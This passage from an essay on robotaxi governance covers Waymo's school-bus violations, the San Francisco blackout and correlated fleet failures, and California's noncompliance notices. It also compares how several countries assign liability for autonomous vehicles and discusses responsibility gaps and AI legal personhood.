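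Neither count is fair, because the fleet meets far more buses than any one person does, and a person who seldom passes a bus illegally would probably avoid a second ticket that semester even if she had learned nothing from the first. Violations per stopped bus would be a better measure. In Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, but does not say how many of those buses had their stop arms out.

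The 98% figure does measure whether offenders change after a warning, which matters to parents. Waymo's cars passed more buses in December and January, after the fix. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) describes a video from 19 December in which a Waymo slows but doesn't fully stop as an adult and a child cross in front of it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026".

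Both statements are weaker than they sound. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came almost a year after that. Suppose there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the next 50 weeks. Two-thirds would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by nearly two-thirds. The real numbers aren't public because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's reply is about citations, which depend on somebody recording the violation and acting on it. Citations would probably also fall over the summer, when schools close.

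The later incidents may not share a cause with the earlier ones. On 12 January the Waymo did stop, and it moved only after a worker gave it a wrong answer. Changing how the software ranks the risk of obstructing a bus wouldn't prevent that mistake. Better training for the worker might, and software that kept a car still when its own cameras detected a stop arm might prevent the car from acting on a wrong answer. If NHTSA looked only at the software version, it could find the original fault fixed while cars continued to pass buses.

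### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. Before crossing a junction with a dead traffic light, the cars sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once, the company says, that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited and added to the congestion.

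Asking was a sensible precaution for any single car. Suppose 600 cars each ask one question, and a worker takes 30 seconds to answer. If the questions arrive evenly over an hour, five workers can handle the 10 that arrive each minute. If all 600 arrive in the same minute, 70 workers need more than four minutes to answer them. A car that waits four minutes at a junction may block the cars behind it, including other Waymos. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the jams, and suggested that the jams might be hard to clear if the company handled each car independently.

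Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and that they worked in smaller outages. So the same behaviour by the same kind of car went from harmless to obstructive because the fleet had grown. No test of one vehicle could have revealed this. Asking "what if everybody did that?" about a car in a fleet is close to forecasting what will happen, whereas it is usually a hypothetical objection when asked of a person.

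CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives a partly different explanation: the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. It reports that most of them pulled over and parked, but in 63 reported cases cars stopped in intersections. Each explanation could be true of some of the cars. Outsiders can't tell how many stalled while waiting for a worker, because a Waymo lawyer called that number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). A city supervisor also said stalled Waymos had got in the way of emergency vehicles heading for the burning substation.

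If the 63 cases were all there were, the cars got stuck at fewer than one in 100 of the dark junctions. That sounds like a good record, but an average conceals how failures are distributed. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars are on the road whenever the lights go out, and each has a 1% chance of getting stuck:

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Average number stuck per blackout** | 10 | 10 |
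| **In 99 blackouts out of 100** | Usually between 4 and 16 | 0 |
| **In the other one** | A few more or fewer | 1,000 |

If the cars had separate faults, more than 30 would get stuck in fewer than one blackout in a million. A city can tow 10 cars while other traffic goes round them, but 1,000 stuck cars could block the roads that tow trucks and ambulances need. The shared fault is also easy to miss beforehand. After 20 blackouts, there would still be an 82% chance that it had never appeared, and the fleet would have a perfect record. Engineers call it correlated failure when many parts fail together because they have something in common.

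The blackout was a mild case, since most of the cars kept going or parked. Human drivers' mistakes can also be correlated. Human drivers were stuck in the same gridlock, and the drivers who passed the Austin bus may have been copying each other. But people usually notice different things and lose patience at different times, so they seldom all stop for the same reason.

Emergencies expose shared faults because they put many cars in the same unusual situation. In May 2026, Waymo issued another recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A storm that floods one such road is likely to flood several. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argued that, after the blackout, regulators should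 demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for backup remote staff in case of a catastrophic failure.

Koopman's demand is more important, because extra staff can't help a car that has lost its connection. The car has to get out of the way by itself.

### Copying what one car learns

Sharing a program also has a large advantage. Kuipers pointed out that engineers may be able to copy moral expertise from one robot to a similar enough robot, which nobody can do with people. He added that if driverless cars have the same ethical knowledge, one car's behavior is evidence of how far people can trust the others.

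Suppose a fault makes a car illegally pass one stopped school bus in every 1,000, and each car meets one such bus a week. A single car would pass a bus illegally about once in 19 years. Testers who watched 100 of these encounters would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, it would happen about three times a week, so the company could find the fault quickly and remove it from every car. Three thousand human drivers with equally rare lapses would also pass about three buses a week, but each lapse would have its own cause, and ticketing one driver would not correct the others.

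When errors are spread out over time, sharing a fault across a fleet doesn't increase the total harm, and it makes the harm easier to stop. A shared fault is much worse when the errors happen at the same time, as in a blackout.

The school-bus recall shows how quickly a fleet can be corrected. Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the last installation of the fix. Installation took 12 days, and most of the rest went on noticing the pattern, finding the cause and testing the correction. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, when it was still updating the fleet. Eight weeks is quick compared with changing the habits of a city's drivers, but the later incidents show that copying a correction to every car isn't enough if the correction is incomplete.

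Copying spreads faults just as efficiently. The August release carried the school-bus fault to every car that received it, including cars that may have stopped correctly for buses all spring. A company can reduce this risk by giving a release to a few cars first and waiting. But in the example above, 30 cars would take about 100 weeks to meet the 3,000 buses needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Simulations can speed this up, but only if their designers think to include school buses.

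Kuipers's point about evidence also has limits. It applies only to cars with the same software, so a good record loses some of its value at each update. It also works better for bad behaviour than for good. If one car passes a stopped bus because of its software, every car with that software can do the same, but one car stopping correctly doesn't show that it or the others will always stop. And if a car passes a bus because a worker gave it a wrong answer, the next car might not, because a different worker might give it the right one.

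Kuipers left open the question of when one robot can simply use what another has learned. Waymo and the Austin school district worked together to collect data on how bus lights look in various conditions. The data should help a car at an Austin bus stop, but a district elsewhere may run buses with different lights.

### What is individual about a driverless taxi?

A driverless taxi still counts as individually embodied. It can detect only what its own sensors reach, and it can run over a child on one street while every other car in the fleet is parked. The woman on the crosswalk has to deal with the car in front of her. The blackout makes the body seem more important, since a car that loses its connection has only its own body to rely on.

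A robotaxi gets most of what would make a person an individual from outside the car. Its habits come from its software version, it learns from the fleet's experience and the company's engineers, and a worker in another state or country makes some of its judgements. Kuipers listed robots with bodies, systems without bodies and corporations as separate kinds of members of society, but a robotaxi service combines all three.

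Each car should follow much the same norms as a human driver, such as stopping for school buses and keeping junctions clear. A fleet also needs norms that no individual driver has needed, because its cars could together stop a city's traffic even if each one followed every norm written for a single driver. For instance, the company that runs the fleet should limit how many cars can depend on the same staff at once, and should check what happens if every car makes the same choice in the same hour.

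Robots that run the same software can fairly share a reputation. Distrusting a person for what others like her have done is prejudice, since she has a mind of her own. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools urged their bus drivers to take extra care whenever they saw a Waymo near a stop. A particular Waymo may never have passed a stopped bus, but the drivers are right to be wary of it if it runs the same software as those that have.

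## Who answers when a robot breaks a rule?

When a driverless car breaks a rule, somebody has to answer for it. In September 2025, police officers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but had no way to decide who was responsible. The car pulled over and connected them to a Waymo employee, KTNV reported. The officers told the company about the mistake but didn't write a ticket, because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", according to a police post that Newsday (2025) quoted.

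A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* that a ticket for a moving violation, such as an illegal turn, had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence. A parking ticket goes to the car's registered owner. So San Francisco could fine Waymo when one of its cars parked illegally, but no officer could cite anyone when a Waymo car ran a red light.

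### California's notices of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer, meaning the company responsible for the driving system. The notice identifies the car, the alleged violation, and the time and place, and confirms that the car was driving itself.

Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who issues a notice of noncompliance after a traffic stop tells the company's remote staff about it and leaves it with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to an employee who comes to the scene. The company then has 72 hours from receiving the notice to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer believed the car was a danger to people. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

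This procedure relies on companies to forward complaints about themselves. Maxwell describes a Waymo filmed in November driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket on its windscreen. A notice in a glove compartment is much easier to overlook. Police could solve this by sending the DMV a copy of the notice.

Other rules deal with emergencies. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can also electronically close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out.

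Three days after police could start issuing notices, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes, although the city had planned a geofence. An order to leave would have done little, because the stalled cars couldn't move and tow trucks couldn't get through. Some removals took three to four hours. The mayor has since asked the state to make companies prove in tests that their cars can handle large events.

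### Have the notices worked?

The 2024 law behind the notices was weakened before it passed. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reports that the bill's author wanted police to be able to ticket driverless cars, but legislators reduced this to a report to the DMV. According to the bill's official analysis, the bill didn't establish what would happen to a company that received a notice.

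The DMV's new regulations partly fill that gap. Previously, the department could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it had acted against just two companies, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV instead got the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. Now it can order a company to run fewer cars, operate for shorter hours or use fewer roads, which matters because a regulator whose only penalty is a ban will hesitate to use it.

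The notices themselves carry no fine. In Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, calls them an indirect way of enforcing the law. In the same article, Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley compares them to how regulators handle a power plant that pollutes more than its permit allows. Regulators record the violation, discuss it with the company, and can eventually shut the plant down.

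This approach suits a fleet fairly well. The engineer Philip Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, whereas a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns. For example, Digital Trends' *Waymo’s driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin* reports that Waymo's 83 parking citations in the city totaled only $9,325, but 64 of them involved tow-away zones. The company has little reason to mind such a small sum, but an engineer could tell from the list of citations what to fix.

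No count of the notices appears to be public yet, so we can't tell how often police use them. The DMV's most important action since July was to bar Waymo from freeways in November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections. The ban is good evidence that the DMV will restrict a fleet, but not that the notices prompted the ban, since the department cited none.

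Moon (2026) reports in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* that California will fine robotaxi companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The fine can reach $10,000 under a law due to take effect in 2028, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

Thirty minutes is too long, because the cars that held up ambulances after the Austin shooting apparently did so for only a few minutes, and the same conduct in California would cost a company nothing. The law's other requirements will probably help more. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, lists them, including a contact who can help at the scene and a way to disable a car when a first responder asks. It adds that during San Francisco's blackout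 in December 2025, responders reportedly waited up to 53 minutes to reach the companies.

### Who counts as the driver?

Florida answers the San Bruno officers' question differently, by treating the driving system itself as the car's operator whenever it is switched on. This resembles Kuipers's idea of membership, but a driving system can't pay a ticket or appear in court, so the label is useful only if another rule connects the system to a company. A 2017 Texas law made such a connection by treating the system's owner as the operator when judging whether the car had obeyed traffic law.

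Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which isn't yet fully in force, requires every self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that accepts responsibility for how the vehicle drives and can be fined or lose its authorisation. A vehicle with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. Under the Act, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it. Regulators therefore judge what the vehicle did and then hold the company responsible, which is the approach the member-of-society view implies.

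Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a human who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time. The vehicle's holder, usually its owner, must make sure somebody carries out these duties.

| Place | Who answers for the driving? | Who pays an injured person? |
|---|---|---|
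| **California** | The manufacturer, through notices and its permit | Whoever loses the lawsuit |
| **Florida** | The driving system, as "operator" | Whoever loses the lawsuit |
| **Britain** | The authorised company and, where there is one, the licensed operator | The vehicle's insurer, which can then claim the money from whoever was at fault |
| **Germany** | The holder, the technical supervisor and the manufacturer, each for particular duties | The holder, even if nobody was careless, usually through insurance |

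Poland follows the German pattern during tests of autonomous cars. Geekweek's *Zmiana przepisów. Co się dzieje, gdy samochody autonomiczne łamią prawo?* reports that Poland has allowed these tests on public roads since June 2026, with a licensed driver on board, and that the vehicle's holder is liable for any damage.

The British and German rules are better for an injured cyclist, because she knows whom to ask for money without first finding out what went wrong. But the party best placed to pay her may not be able to correct the car. A holder can buy insurance but usually can't rewrite the software. This will matter more as the industry divides up the work. Smith points out that one company could develop a driving system, another could install it in a vehicle, and others could buy the vehicles. Britain requires one company to accept responsibility before the car goes on the road, which prevents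 years of dispute among these companies over who is to blame.

### Judging the product or the driving

If an injured person has to sue, the court can judge the car as a product and decide whether it was defective, or it can judge how the car drove and decide whether a reasonable driver would have done the same.

The European Union's new product liability directive takes the first approach. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the company was careless.

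Proving a claim can be difficult when the evidence is inside a company's computers. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) describes a similar problem for people trying to enforce their privacy rights, who have to identify the responsible company, prove what it did, and find a court that will take the case. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect if a company refuses, if there was an obvious malfunction, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

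William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman prefer the second approach. They propose that the law hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would pay if the computer drove in a way that would be negligent for a person. Courts already judge human drivers by their conduct, so if someone runs a red light and dents your car, you don't need an expert to explain the driver's thinking. Widen and Koopman think you shouldn't need one to explain the software either, particularly when the expert would cost more than the repair.

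A crash in October 2021 shows how the two tests work. A test car run by the company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The State Assembly's overview recounts what federal investigators found. Tiny rounding errors in the car's calculations made a diagnostic check conclude, wrongly, that the car wasn't where it thought it was. The driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. Suppose that the city had sued for the price of the sign:

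| | Was the product defective? | Did the car drive reasonably? |
|---|---|---|
| **What the city must prove** | A fault made the car less safe than it should have been and caused the crash. | A careful driver would not have hit the sign. |
| **Best evidence** | The company's code and records | Video, or the marks on the road |
| **Likely answer** | Yes | No |
| **What it tells engineers** | Which check to correct | Only that the car drove badly |

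Pony.ai would probably have lost under either test. Proving the defect might not even have required an expert, because American courts sometimes infer one from an obvious malfunction, as courts can under the EU directive. The tests differ more when nothing malfunctions. For example, a car might detect a cyclist correctly but pass 40 centimetres from her elbow because its designers gave too much weight to saving time. Under the reasonable-driver test, a video would probably be enough to show negligence. Under the product test, in many US states, she would have to show that a safer design was practical, and the company would respond with statistics on its cars' overall safety.

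Those statistics are the basis of one objection to Widen and Koopman's proposal. A driverless car makes some mistakes that no careful person would make, and its manufacturer would pay for them without getting credit for the crashes the car prevented. But human drivers don't get such credit either, and a safer fleet would still save money. If a taxi company's human drivers negligently cause 100 crashes a year at $50,000 each, the company owes $5 million. If a driverless fleet causes 20 such crashes, its manufacturer would owe $1 million.

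A better objection is that a human standard can be too low. If Waymo's figures for the Santa Monica crash are right, an attentive human would have hit the girl at 14 mph, and the car hit her at 6. Suppose a software fault had delayed the car's braking so that it also hit her at 14. The car would have done as well as a reasonable driver, but she would have been hurt much less if the software had worked. The product test could catch this fault, so injured people should be able to use either test. The reasonable-driver test suits most ordinary crashes, and the product test covers cases where a car fails to do what its makers could easily have made it do.

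### The responsibility gap

A company may have to pay under either test, but some philosophers worry that nobody will deserve the blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. If a machine changes its own rules as it learns, its makers gradually lose both abilities. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, in which a machine's decision causes harm but it seems unfair to blame any person.

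Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined one that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose its own targets, and the commanding officer couldn't control which ones it chose. Punishing the weapon is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons in war.

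Matthias's argument applies only partly to today's driverless taxis. They don't rewrite their own rules on the road, and the company that runs them tests each new version of the software before installing it. Its engineers still can't predict every decision the cars make, but blame doesn't usually require that. A dog's owner can be to blame for a bite without having known whom the dog would bite. Once Waymo knew that its cars were passing stopped school buses, it could foresee that they might do so again. It is fair to blame the company for a later incident if it didn't do enough to prevent it.

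Another reply is that somebody can agree in advance to take responsibility. In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens compared this to signing a blank cheque. Britain's authorised companies do something similar when they apply for permission to put a vehicle on the road. This works well for compensation but less well for blame, because it would be unfair to think worse of an executive for a crash she couldn't have prevented, even if she generously offered to take the blame.

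So there is sometimes a gap in responsibility, when a company has been careful and its car makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. This already happens without robots. If a healthy driver has a heart attack at the wheel and kills someone, we don't look for a person to condemn. The most important things are to help the victim's family and find out what happened. The gap would be much worse if companies could avoid responsibility by building systems they didn't understand and then pleading ignorance, which is a good reason to hold them liable for harm even when they have been careful.

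The opposite mistake may be more common. The philosopher John Danaher argues that people will still want to punish somebody when a robot does harm, and may choose the wrong target. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, although federal investigators criticised its safety culture and found that its software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The driver was at fault, but so were people who had far more control over the car. Remote workers and German technical supervisors could easily end up in her position.

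### Could the robot itself be liable?

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The comparison was with corporations, which can owe money although they aren't human. In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. The Commission never proposed such a law, and by 2020 the Parliament itself held that AI systems have no legal personality.

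The main problem with holding a robot liable is that it has no money unless somebody gives it some. Suppose a delivery robot worth $5,000 knocks over an old man, whose treatment costs $200,000. If only the robot is liable, he can get at most $5,000, and the company can buy another robot. Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned about this in 2017. A government could require the robot to carry insurance, but it can just as easily require the owner to do so, as it already does for cars. Electronic personhood would therefore let companies avoid paying without giving victims anything new.

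Idaho barred personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Both laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. They probably don't prevent a state from calling a driving system the "operator" of a car, since an operator in that sense doesn't need the right to own property or sue.

In the 2025 paper *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Developers would have to build agents that refuse to break important laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when users tell them to. One of the researchers' worries is that a criminal or a corrupt official could otherwise use AI agents as henchmen that always obey, whereas human henchmen sometimes refuse because they have a conscience or fear prison.

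Putting the duty on the agent has a practical advantage, because many crimes depend on what a person knew or intended. Suppose a passenger tells a car to get to the airport by any means necessary, and it drives along a crowded sidewalk. The passenger and the engineers may not have intended that, so perhaps no human has committed a crime. But if the car has a legal duty to keep off the sidewalk, we can say at once that it broke the law, and then look for the people who failed to make it comply.

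O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal is close to Kuipers's view of membership. Even if today's machines have no real obligations, a legal duty can set a standard for judging their conduct, as long as the law also names the people responsible for meeting it. If the law didn't name them, the duty would have the same weakness as Florida's "operator".

### What can punishment achieve?

Until 1846, an English jury could order the owner of a cart that had killed someone to give it up to the Crown or, more often, to pay its value. This punished the object in name, but only the owner felt the penalty. Juries later began to set large sums for locomotives after fatal railway accidents. Parliament then abolished the practice, and in the same year it let the families of people killed by someone's wrongful act sue for compensation.

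Punishing a driverless car to make it suffer would be pointless, but some aims of punishment don't depend on suffering. Taking a dangerous car off the road protects people, and engineers can correct its software more reliably than a prison can reform a driver. Only deterrence has to work through people, because it requires someone who wants to avoid the penalty.

Fines are a weak deterrent when they are small compared with the cost of preventing the violation. If a company's cars block first responders for over half an hour on 10 occasions in a year, California's new penalty will cost it at most $100,000. Keeping a crew on call day and night takes four or five full-time workers, who would cost considerably more. It therefore makes sense for the law to require local help directly rather than rely on fines to encourage it.

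Exclusion is much more powerful, but it also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Given Waymo's crash record, removing its whole fleet would send its passengers back to more dangerous cars. Regulators should therefore usually restrict a fleet only where it has performed badly, as California did on freeways. A complete ban makes sense when the company has lied about safety, as Cruise did, because regulators can no longer tell where its cars are safe. Britain's Act also makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information, and managers can go to prison for it. The threat of prison may deter managers more than a fine that shareholders pay.

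None of these penalties works on a company that is about to close. Before letting a company put robots on the sidewalk, a city should therefore require insurance and a deposit large enough to pay somebody to collect the robots if the company closes.
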